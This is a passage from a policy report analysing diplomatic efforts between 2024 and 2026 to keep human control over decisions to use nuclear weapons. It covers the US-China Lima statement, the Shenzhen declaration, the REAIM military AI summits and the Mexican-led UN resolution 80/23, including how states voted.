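The statement seems to have required neither side to give up anything, since neither military appears to have intended to let AI make the launch decision. Sullivan himself supplied the best evidence. When asked in Lima how imminent the danger was, he said he did not believe anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist, recalled on ChinaTalk that when he proposed an American promise in mid-2021, Defense Department officials found the idea "weird" and wondered why anyone would let AI decide. Months before Lima, Paul Scharre, who writes on military AI, had called strict human control "a low bar" for an agreement (Keaten, 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*).

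Sullivan's reply is that the danger lay further off, in two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He saw the sentence as a foundation and said that one had to start somewhere. This view has some merit. China had passed up the same principle at least twice in the previous year, and by agreeing to the Lima sentence it showed that it was willing to say something jointly with Washington even if that put some distance between Beijing and Moscow. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (April 2025) called the results of the two countries' AI talks modest and the Lima statement their most significant advance. Scharre, who had thought the bar low, still judged the statement "a valuable first step" in a retrospective article with Michael Depp for War on the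 Rocks.

China gave up little militarily by agreeing to the 2024 statement, though it did make a diplomatic concession. The statement would matter little unless the two governments acted on it, and for well over a year they did not. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice.

### After Lima

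China returned to the subject on its own in November 2025, in its first white paper on arms control since 2005. The Arms Control Association quotes a sentence from it that calls for "human beings" to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, to prevent unauthorized actions. This sentence covers weapons in general, while the Lima sentence covered only nuclear use. But "responsibility" is weaker than control over a decision, because a person can bear ultimate responsibility for an action that a machine chose. The word "relevant" also lets China decide which systems it means. And the aim of preventing unauthorized actions, like the "persistent positive control" of the 2022 working paper, does not address bad advice to a leader.

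Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, warned that the white paper would disappoint anyone hoping for more openness about China's arsenal and strategic thinking, though he thought such openness was never likely. Outsiders therefore learned a little more about China's principles but nothing that would help them judge whether its command system follows them.

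The American side was meanwhile looking for a successor to the Geneva talks. Sullivan, by then out of government, argued in early 2026 that Trump and Xi should direct their officials to resume discussions on AI risk and build on the Lima sentence. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposed that the two governments tell each other how they assess particular risks and what they do about them, update each other regularly, and get in touch between meetings if something urgent happened. It did not want the dialogue to be a negotiation. In September 2026, the month of Xi's visit to the United States, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI. This gave them a regular place to discuss human control for the first time since Geneva, but it would not include Russia, Britain or France.

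A wider agreement briefly seemed possible that November. The Russian news site Pravda.Ru relayed a South China Morning Post report that Russia, China and the United States were seeking an agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, with discussions on the sidelines of the Shenzhen summit. Russia could conceivably have agreed. It had objected to phrases such as "meaningful human control" on the ground that international law does not define them, but the Lima sentence contains none of the phrases it had rejected. In its national report for the 2026 NPT conference, Russia also claimed that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in its nuclear forces.

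There was reason, however, to be cautious about the report. Pravda.Ru was repeating another outlet's story, and before the 2023 Woodside summit the South China Morning Post had reported that a similar pledge was coming, but none was made.

### The Shenzhen declaration

Xi, Putin and Trump met on 19 November 2026. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) describes this as the first meeting of the leaders of the world's three largest nuclear powers. This time there was a common text. The White House and the Russian and Chinese foreign ministries published similar versions, which differed mainly in the order of the leaders and countries in the preamble.

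Xinhua's full English text, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has a short preamble and four points. The three countries pledge to reform the United Nations, plan to increase supplies of refined fuel, and declare that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction. In the last point, they reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and say they "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

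The declaration does not mention AI, human control, or the decision to use nuclear weapons. Published accounts of the summit do not make clear whether the three governments tried and failed to include a sentence on human control or never seriously negotiated one. The fourth point could cover the subject, since keeping people in charge of launch decisions is a standard example of nuclear risk reduction as Sullivan defined it, but the three set no date or agenda for the dialogue. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported Putin's assessment that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

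Trump had wanted a treaty to replace New START that would include China, and he remarked at the start of the meeting that giving up nuclear weapons was not easy. The declaration does not mention negotiations on reductions, which China has consistently refused. Its sentence on nuclear war goes back to Ronald Reagan, who used it in 1984 and repeated it in a joint statement with the Soviet Union in 1985. Russia had last endorsed it shortly before invading Ukraine, so a renewed Russian signature has some value. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the reaffirmation positive but added that "we need much more than rhetoric".

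Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed AI and agreed that guardrails were good, but in the remarks The Korea Times reported, he did not explain what the guardrails would cover. The Lima sentence therefore remained the only statement on human control that an American and a Chinese president had affirmed together, and Putin had not joined it.

### Those outside the room

European governments reacted mainly to what the summit meant for Ukraine. On the day of the meeting, Ukraine's allies gathered in Berlin to show support for Kyiv, and Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, told reporters that "a Yalta format will not bring peace". He was comparing Shenzhen to the 1945 conference where Soviet, American and British leaders shaped postwar Europe. Andriy Sybiha, Ukraine's foreign minister, was partly reassured by how little the summit had produced and wrote that Shenzhen had not been the "Yalta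 of Putin's dreams". Putin argued that Yalta had only codified existing realities.

The fear behind these remarks extended beyond Europe. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), the meeting unnerved smaller countries that suspected the three leaders of wanting to divide the world into spheres of influence. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, was struck most by the passage on international courts and concluded, "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, argued that nearly every commitment protected the three from accountability, promised more fuel or repeated an old promise.

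These critics' objections concerned Ukraine, the courts and the right of three governments to speak for everyone else. None complained that human control was missing. The omission was especially pointed for Britain and France, whose 2022 working paper had offered human control as one of the measures that would put the sentence on nuclear war into practice. In Shenzhen the other three P5 states repeated the sentence without the measures. The dialogue they promised is between "the three countries", although France had taken over the chair of the five-state P5 process only that summer.

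## The military AI summits in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

While American officials pressed China for a joint statement, the Netherlands and South Korea ran a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), whose texts any government could endorse. The summits cover all kinds of military AI, and only the Seoul text contains a clause on human control of nuclear weapons.

| Summit | Outcome text | Endorsing states | United States | China | Nuclear clause |
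|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 to just over 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed | No |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Yes |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 by mid-2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | No |

### How the summits work

In 2021 a motion in the Dutch parliament called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons. According to Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023), the motion led to the first summit, which produced a political commitment rather than a treaty.

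The Dutch invited companies, research institutes, international organizations and campaigners as well as governments, and experts could sign up on a website, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Registration now open for REAIM Summit 2023* (2022). Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* puts attendance at about 2,000. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* reported that the Dutch did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, and that the South Koreans left it out in 2024 for the same reason. Russia, which has the most nuclear warheads, therefore had no part in either summit's text.

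South Korea co-hosted the second summit with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and Britain. Between February and June 2024 the organizers held regional consultations in Singapore, Türkiye, Kenya and Chile, and one online for Europe and North America. Officials from 14 Latin American and Caribbean states, including Mexico and Brazil, attended the meeting in Chile. The South Korean government (2024) promised to take the opinions it gathered into account when preparing the summit.

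Each government decides whether to endorse the outcome text, and can do so after the summit ends. No government can block the text. The summits therefore avoided what happened at the 2022 NPT review conference, where Russia alone prevented a final document. But this also means the texts put little pressure on governments that dislike them.

### The Hague and the American declaration

Wopke Hoekstra, then the Dutch foreign minister, said when he opened the first summit that only prudence had prevented nuclear escalation over the past decades, and he asked what would happen once technology could make decisions faster than people can think. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* quoted the remark. Yet none of the 25 points in the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023) mentions nuclear weapons. Its endorsers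 agreed to work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions made with AI, and they stressed human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". A president with six minutes to judge a warning faces that limitation, but the document offers no remedy for it.

Endorsing the Call to Action committed a government to very little. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023), endorsing countries wanted responsible use of AI to be higher on the political agenda and would promote initiatives to that end. Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, put the number of endorsers at more than 60. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a law-journal article, put it at 57, with Brazil, India,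 Israel and South Africa absent. China joined the United States, Britain and France in endorsing the call, but also recommended working through the United Nations, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

On the last day of the summit, the United States published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) recounts that American officials wanted to define irresponsible behaviour "in far more granular detail". The declaration's twelve best practices included the 2022 clause from Britain, France and the United States. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* reports that the wording changed from "we will maintain" to "States should maintain". This turned a promise three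 governments had made about their own weapons into advice to every country, including the great majority that have no nuclear weapons. By October 2023 the United States had not announced any other endorsers.

The revised version drew many more endorsements. Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November that 32 states had endorsed it (Steene and Jenks, 2023, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*). The number soon reached 47 (Vergun, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*) and passed 50 by the following March.

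The Americans had dropped the nuclear clause. AGORA's full text of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) has ten measures and no reference to nuclear weapons. Jenkins of the State Department had mentioned a "stumbling block". According to the fuller explanation in Depp's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), many signatories feared that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimize them. To a government that wants to ban the weapons, a rule on how to decide about using them can imply that there is an acceptable way to use them. Depp is a think-tank analyst and did not take part in the negotiations, but his account fits Jenkins's remark. Steene, a Pentagon adviser who helped develop the declaration, wrote a commentary on it with Jenks that does not mention nuclear weapons.

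The revised text still covered some AI in nuclear systems. Steene and Jenks read "military AI capabilities" to include decision-support systems and software that combines intelligence and surveillance data, which would cover much of what an early-warning centre might use. The endorsing states agreed to test such systems rigorously, train their users to resist automation bias, and be able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. The 2022 clause contains none of these duties. But none of the ten measures expressly requires a person to decide on a nuclear launch.

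### Seoul and the Blueprint for Action

Depp urged Washington to move the clause elsewhere, preferably to the P5 process. The clause reappeared in Seoul six months later, in paragraph 5 of the Blueprint for Action. The copy in Digital Watch's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024) matches the 2022 wording from "human control and involvement" to "nuclear weapons employment".

The Blueprint invites states, companies, universities and others to stress that maintaining human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons is "especially crucial". Britain, France and the United States undertook in 2022 to maintain that control, whereas endorsers of the Blueprint agree only that it matters. The Blueprint also omits the three countries' reference to long-standing policy, which makes sense for governments that never had a nuclear policy of this kind. It adds that the clause is "without prejudice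 to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons".

That addition addresses the objection Depp described, since a government can now endorse the clause and still hold that nobody should have nuclear weapons. It probably helped bring in states that had balked at the American text, though the lists alone cannot prove it.

For military AI in general, the Blueprint's endorsers agreed only that "appropriate" human involvement must continue, which lets each government decide how much is appropriate. The nuclear clause lacks that qualifier, although its word "critical" leaves governments some of the same discretion. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, named human control of nuclear weapons as one of three points in the Blueprint that could matter most for later norms.

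*Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, puts the number of supporting states at 61. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* puts attendance at 96 countries, so roughly a third of those present did not support the text. Britain, France, the United States and Pakistan endorsed it, according to the Arms Control Association. Depp had written in March that Pakistan, India and Israel had made no statement on human control, so Pakistan seems to have been the first nuclear-armed state outside the five to accept the principle.

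China sent a delegation but did not endorse the Blueprint, and it never explained why. Fox News (2024) reported that when journalists asked the next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the delegation had set out China's principles and referred them to Xi's initiative on AI governance. China may have objected to the breadth of the clause, since Xi accepted a narrower sentence in Lima two months later.

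Beijing may also have wanted to avoid endorsing what looked like an American agenda, particularly as it had already said it preferred to work through the United Nations. The Blueprint mentions the American declaration by name, and South Korean officials acknowledged that the two covered much of the same ground, according to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military*.

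### A Coruña and the missing clause

Spain held the third summit on 4 and 5 February 2026, after a delay from the previous year. Of the 85 countries present, 35 had signed the Pathways to Action by the close, according to Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*. Others signed later, and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 countries, including Britain, France, Pakistan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Austria. India and Mexico are not on the list, though Mexico had led a United Nations resolution on AI in nuclear command only months earlier.

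At A Coruña, for the first time, neither the United States nor China endorsed the outcome. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, noted that both had sent much smaller delegations than to Seoul, but quoted no official reason from either government. They thought that other countries, unsure of their future relations with Washington, found it hard to sign principles that a great power might oppose. Delegates gave Reuters a similar explanation, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration*. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which rely heavily on American protection against Russia, are not on Spain's list of endorsing countries. Their absence fits this explanation, but they may have had other reasons.

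*REAIM Pathways to Action*, from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, omits the earlier nuclear clause. The word "nuclear" appears nowhere in its 28 paragraphs, although it mentions artificial superintelligence as an example of progress that might advance faster than testing. The most closely related paragraph covers decision-support systems, which should "support, not replace" human judgement. Under that paragraph, the appropriate level of human involvement depends on the context, the function and other factors, so there is no set minimum for a nuclear launch.

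The Pathways did not withdraw the clause either. The document describes itself as building on the Blueprint and invites governments to raise awareness of the principles in both. The Seoul endorsements still stand, but a government that joined only in 2026 has not endorsed the clause on nuclear weapons.

The omission is more striking because the summits' advisers had asked for much more. HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026) recounts how the Dutch government launched a Global Commission on military AI in The Hague. In September 2025 the commission recommended a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to authorize nuclear use. The drafters in Spain took note of the commission's report but highlighted other parts of it.

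RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) found the omission unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That cannot fully explain it, since Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States had all accepted the clause seventeen months earlier, and the Trump administration repeated its own promise of human control in May 2026. RSIS also notes that every nuclear-armed state had just voted against the Mexican-led resolution or abstained, which is a better clue. The hosts may have preferred to keep that dispute out of their summit, but this is a guess.

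Leaving the clause out did not win more support in A Coruña, where the number of endorsers fell by about a quarter from Seoul. China endorsed neither the Seoul text, which had the clause, nor the A Coruña text, which did not, so its objections in Seoul were probably not only about nuclear weapons. After the Americans removed the clause from their own declaration in 2023, the number of endorsers grew from none to more than 50, but they had also changed other wording and lobbied for months. By 2026 a government's relations with Washington seem to have mattered more than any single paragraph.

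### What the endorsements add

Nearly all of the 61 governments that endorsed the clause in Seoul cannot break it, because they have no nuclear weapons. The Netherlands is a partial exception because Dutch pilots train to drop the American bombs stored in their country, and "executing" could reasonably cover their part in a strike. Most of the others were expressing an opinion about how a few foreign governments should behave. Depp had warned, when arguing for a wider American declaration, that talking only to those who already agree merely writes down an existing norm.

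The opinion of dozens of states still had some effect. China's refusal in Seoul was public, so Beijing had to answer for it. Reporters asked Mao about it the next day and Sullivan in Lima. Pakistan's endorsement is a more solid gain, because it added a nuclear-armed state outside both the NPT and the P5 process. States without nuclear weapons also got something in return, since the clause now appeared next to the goal of abolishing those weapons.

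The endorsers adopted the 2022 wording without defining its terms, so additional endorsements make the phrase more familiar but no clearer. They also set up no system for reporting on compliance. Foreign and defence officials from much of the world had attended the regional consultations and could have pressed the nuclear states on both points.

Horowitz and Kahn advised middle powers to continue the summits regardless of how far the United States and China take part. They also suggested more help for countries with less experience of military AI, perhaps including work that Washington had done under its own declaration. This advice makes sense for testing and training, where smaller armed forces can learn from one another. It works less well for nuclear launch decisions, because Britain, France and Pakistan, the only nuclear-armed states to endorse the Spanish text, together hold about 685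 of the 9,745 warheads in the world's military stockpiles, or 7 per cent. In late February 2026, RSIS saw no sign yet of whether there would be another summit in 2027.

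## The United Nations resolution led by Mexico, 2025

Mexico took the subject to the United Nations General Assembly, which records how each country votes, whereas a government that disliked a summit text could leave it unsigned. On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the possible risks of integrating AI into the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* calls it the Assembly's first attempt to deal with these risks. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it, although the preamble cites promises of human control that four of them had already made. Two of those four, Britain and France, voted against it.

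### From draft to resolution

Disarmament resolutions begin in the Assembly's First Committee, which includes all member states. Mexico started consulting other delegations in July 2025, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. The draft, numbered L.56, is dated 16 October. The United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a library record, lists its six sponsors as Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico, all parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Ten more governments, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland, added their names later.

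Mexico's delegate presented the draft on 30 October, telling the committee, "This is your text," and promising that it would cost nothing and create no new mechanism or process. That removed one likely objection, since Russia and the United States both cited the UN's strained finances when they opposed a new expert group on verifying disarmament.

Delegates did not read out the wording Mexico had given up, but their remarks show the direction of the changes. Most of these remarks come from the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), another automatic transcript, which covers the explanations of vote on 3 November. Egypt's delegate regretted that the draft had lost a "considerable portion" of its ambition on disarmament and on reducing nuclear risk. Switzerland's delegate praised Mexico for making the text more focused and balanced to broaden support, and Japan's delegate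 also valued the revisions.

Some features of the final text fit these accounts. The preamble ends with a paragraph on what AI might do for disarmament, which Australia welcomed. The resolution never mentions the ban treaty, although its six original sponsors belong to it. Britain, France and the United States had complained about references to that treaty in four other drafts the same week, so leaving it out avoided a familiar objection. The word "possible" in the title may be another concession. Egypt and Zimbabwe voted for the text but protested that the risks were real.

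The committee probably voted on 31 October. Mexico's delegate said on 30 October that the vote would take place the next morning, France delivered an explanation "after the vote" on the 31st, and NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reported the adoption on 1 November. fundsforNGOs' *Understanding the UN’s Groundbreaking Resolution on AI in Nuclear Command Systems* (2025) gives the date as 6 November, but on that day the committee voted on a different resolution, about military AI in general.

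The committee voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. A month later, the Assembly voted 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The additional opponent was the Central African Republic.

### The operative paragraphs

The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), sets out its reasons in a preamble and its decisions in four numbered operative paragraphs.

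In paragraph 1, the Assembly "demands" continued human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, whether or not those systems contain AI. "Demands" is among the strongest verbs the Assembly uses, but it does not make the paragraph binding. The paragraph names no particular states, so it applies to India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea as much as to the five nuclear-weapon states.

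Paragraph 1 is broader than the earlier promises. The 2022 clause covers actions "critical" to a decision on nuclear use, and the Lima sentence covers only the decision. Paragraph 1 covers the whole apparatus, including the networks that carry launch orders, and does not let governments decide which parts matter.

Paragraph 1 is looser in another respect, because it requires human control and oversight of systems, whereas the 2022 clause requires human control and involvement in actions. The Assembly did not define "control" or "oversight", and "oversight" describes a person on the loop at least as well as a person in the loop. A government could therefore argue that officers control and oversee a largely automatic warning network if they supervise it and can switch it off, even if nobody checks each alert.

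In paragraph 2, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to adopt and publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control of nuclear command systems that use AI. Operationalizing the principle would presumably mean turning it into procedures, training and technical rules, none of which appear in the 2022 paper or the Lima statement. States should also tell "relevant forums" about these measures and how they carry them out. But they would do so voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", so any of them could decline without departing from the text.

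The published policies should state that AI systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". If this means only that a machine must not order a launch, no government has publicly disagreed. But in Blair's timeline a satellite alarm starts the American president's decision, so one could say that existing warning systems already initiate decisions by themselves. Mexico almost certainly did not mean to outlaw those systems. Under the narrower reading, software could still recommend a launch to a leader who has six minutes to think about it.

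It is also unclear which states paragraph 2 addresses. "Nuclear-weapon States" is the NPT's term for the five nuclear powers it recognizes. If the Assembly meant the term that way, it asked nothing of the other four nuclear-armed states in this paragraph. But India and North Korea both called themselves nuclear-weapon states in the committee's debate on 30 October.

In paragraph 3 the Assembly stresses an urgent need for "common understandings", confidence-building measures and other steps to ensure human control. It assigns this work to existing disarmament bodies, meetings of treaty members and regional forums, with no deadline and no working group. Some of these bodies work poorly. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the UN's standing forum for negotiating treaties, decides by consensus, and in the same debate Mexico's delegate regretted that it still could not start any negotiations.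 In paragraph 4 the Assembly puts the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, in 2026.

The words "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" appear in each of the first three paragraphs and once in the preamble. The Assembly also affirmed that reducing nuclear risk is no substitute for disarmament. States that had feared the American declaration of 2023 would legitimize nuclear weapons therefore had less reason to fear this of Mexico's text. Zimbabwe's delegate still said that his country's vote was not a licence for any use of the weapons.

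The preamble cites two earlier promises. The Assembly takes note of what China and the United States affirmed in Lima and urges "other similar explicit declarations". It then takes note of the French and British policy, quoting the 2022 clause through the words "sovereign decisions". The United States had signed the same clause, but the preamble mentions it only alongside China. In UN usage, "taking note" is neutral, and the call for similar declarations follows the narrower Lima sentence. Even so, the Assembly then demanded human control for everyone, so it was clearly citing both promises as examples to follow.

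### How the votes fell

The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) reports the results for Mexico's text and several related ones, all from the same day.

| Subject of the resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command (80/23) | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Military AI (80/58) | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |
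| Nuclear ban treaty | 119 | 45 | 12 |
| Nuclear disarmament, led by Japan | 147 | 5 | 26 |

The nine votes against resolution 80/23 came from Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Mexico's resolution received almost exactly as many votes in favour as the resolution on the ban treaty, but only nine governments opposed it, while 45 opposed the ban treaty resolution. Japan voted against the ban treaty resolution and abstained on Mexico's, as did many other American allies on Mexico's text. Australia, which relies on American nuclear protection, voted for Mexico's resolution, and so did Switzerland, which had abstained on the ban treaty resolution. The totals don't show how every state moved, but Mexico's concessions seem to have persuaded more governments to switch to abstaining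 than to voting in favour.

Mexico's resolution won nearly twice as many supporters as the Seoul summit's clause on human control, but Britain, France, the United States and Pakistan, which had backed the clause, did not support the resolution.

### Why Britain and France voted against

France delivered its *Explanation of vote* (2025) on 31 October on behalf of itself, Britain and the United States. It covers many resolutions and has three sentences on Mexico's. The three governments say that they have "not been able to support" the text, that it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and that they stand by their commitment to human control and involvement, restating the 2022 clause almost word for word. The Trump administration, nine months into its term, therefore still accepted the full wording, including "all actions critical to", a phrase its own national report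 left out the following year.

Their complaint about benefits is accurate. Two paragraphs of the preamble list dangers, including malfunction, intrusion, hallucinated output and shorter response times. Just one paragraph covers opportunities, and it is limited to how AI could help with verification, transparency and accountability in disarmament. It does not mention, for instance, that software might recognize a scientific rocket sooner than a radar crew or protect command networks from hackers.

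But the complaint about balance does little to explain why Britain and France voted against the resolution when they could have abstained. Australia's delegate also wanted more about opportunities and voted in favour, as did Switzerland's, who thought the text could have said more about how AI might help to prevent nuclear war. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, and India abstained partly because it believed AI could improve nuclear command. Nothing in the four operative paragraphs forbids a government from using AI for any of these purposes.

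Britain and France may have been following the United States, which had broader objections. On 3 November the American delegate told the committee that disarmament was not suffering from "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements" and asked sponsors to stop bringing the same nuclear texts every year. But Britain and France supported a resolution on the nuclear test ban that, according to the UN voting record, only the United States voted against. They also sponsored the resolution on military AI, which the United States opposed. Solidarity may have made a joint position more attractive here, because the three share the 2022 clause, but it did not decide those other votes.

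The operative paragraphs probably mattered more. Mexico's text extends the demand for human control from "critical" actions to whole systems, and it refers to national doctrines in which governments would explain how they apply the principle. It also seeks common understandings, which invites other states to help define "human control". In 2024, the British government refused to officially define autonomous weapons, partly because campaigners would build on the definitions.

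The Seoul Blueprint supports this explanation. Britain and France had endorsed it under the same British government and French president, and it neither defined their clause nor set up reporting. They seem willing to see other governments adopt their wording, but not to accept wording written by others or a UN discussion of what their own wording requires. They have never said this publicly, and doing so would be awkward because they would have to explain what they want to leave outside human control.

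A legal adviser could reasonably worry that a demand for control over every command and communications system would cover automatic message routing and other equipment nobody considers dangerous, or that an ordinary satellite alarm might count as "initiating" a decision. But the resolution was never going to be binding, and China and India showed that a nuclear-armed state could withhold support without voting against it. Britain and France gained little by voting against it rather than abstaining. Egypt's delegate complained that the nuclear-weapon states had "elected to turn their back" even though Mexico had genuinely sought common ground.

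### Definitions, doubts and the other votes

Russia's delegate spoke the day before the committee voted and urged others to oppose the text. He argued that governments should discuss AI in nuclear command as part of strategic stability as a whole, and that nuclear-armed states should do most of the discussing. He also called the initiative premature, saying that governments had no shared definition of AI or of human control and so could interpret any commitment in widely different ways.

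He was right about the definitions, but the third paragraph of Mexico's resolution calls for work on that problem, and Russia opposed the whole text. His preferred forum also offered little, because the five nuclear-weapon states had not held structured talks on AI.

India's delegate made a similar point about concepts "on which there is a lack of common understanding" and added that nobody should stigmatize a whole technology. He said India's position was that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. That position covers about as much as the Lima sentence and much less than the resolution.

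The other nuclear-armed states said less about their votes. Israel's delegates explained their votes on five nuclear texts that week but did not mention Mexico's. Pakistan's delegate discussed nine drafts on the eve of the vote without mentioning Mexico's, so it is unclear why Pakistan, which had endorsed human control in Seoul, would not do so in New York.

Switzerland voted in favour but offered the most detailed criticism. Its delegate thought that the text did not address what is specific to human control in the nuclear field or describe the follow-up work concretely. The Swiss also abstained in a separate vote on the preamble's list of technical failings. In their view, the list mixed ordinary digital risks, such as intrusion, with weaknesses particular to AI, and might exaggerate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

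That paragraph also mistakenly lists "automation biases" among the faults that affect training data and algorithm design, although automation bias is a habit of the people who use a system. Requiring tests of the model would not address this habit, but requiring training for its users might.

Other supporters wanted a stronger text. Egypt's delegate said that the risks extend across the whole life cycle of nuclear weapons and called for an urgent discussion based on scientific evidence. Iran's delegate praised Mexico for stressing the need for "meaningful human control", a phrase that does not appear in the resolution. Australia's delegate had a more modest aim, describing the vote as a "demand signal" to the nuclear-armed states, which would have to manage the risks.

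### The broader resolution on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two summits on military AI, had brought a resolution on military AI to the Assembly a year before Mexico's. That resolution, 79/239 of 24 December 2024, led to a report by the UN Secretary-General. The Assembly adopted their follow-up, resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, on the same day as Mexico's text. Sixty-four governments sponsored resolution 80/58, four times as many as sponsored Mexico's resolution 80/23.

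Britain, France and Pakistan were among the resolution's sponsors, and China and India neither opposed it nor abstained. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. According to the Arms Control Association, the American delegation feared that the resolution would lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. The association connects this view to President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI.

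The United States opposed both Mexico's resolution on nuclear command and the broader one on military AI. Britain and France were willing to discuss military AI at the UN and objected only to the text on nuclear command. Iran voted for Mexico's resolution and abstained on the broader one.

The broader resolution also asked for less than Mexico's, and it did not require any country to publish a doctrine. The Assembly decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva, where governments could share their views on the Secretary-General's report and on possible next steps. These took place on 15–17 June 2026, and non-governmental organizations took part. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first such gathering under UN auspices. In the short term, Mexico's more demanding resolution produced an agenda item.

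### The 2026 session

RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) calls the resolution a key platform for governments to continue discussing the human role in nuclear command. This is generous, because Mexico had won support partly by promising no new process, and the First Committee dealt with 63 texts in 2025. An item on its agenda leads to further debate or action only if a delegation submits a draft or uses its limited speaking time on the subject. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, is more reserved, describing the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

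When the committee met again in 2026, India's delegate repeated on 19 October that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that on 27 October, 150 countries voted for Japan's annual resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons, with seven against and 25 abstaining.

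Neither report mentions a new text on AI in nuclear command or a vote on one. This is weak evidence that there was none, because news outlets cover only a few of the committee's many resolutions. Mexico might have submitted a successor that they did not cover, or waited a year, as the American delegation had urged the sponsors of nuclear texts to do. In drafting any new version, Mexico would have faced the same choice as with the first. Adopting the 2022 wording might have brought Britain and France closer, but Egypt and others already thought that Mexico had conceded too much.

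## The two treaty conferences of 2026

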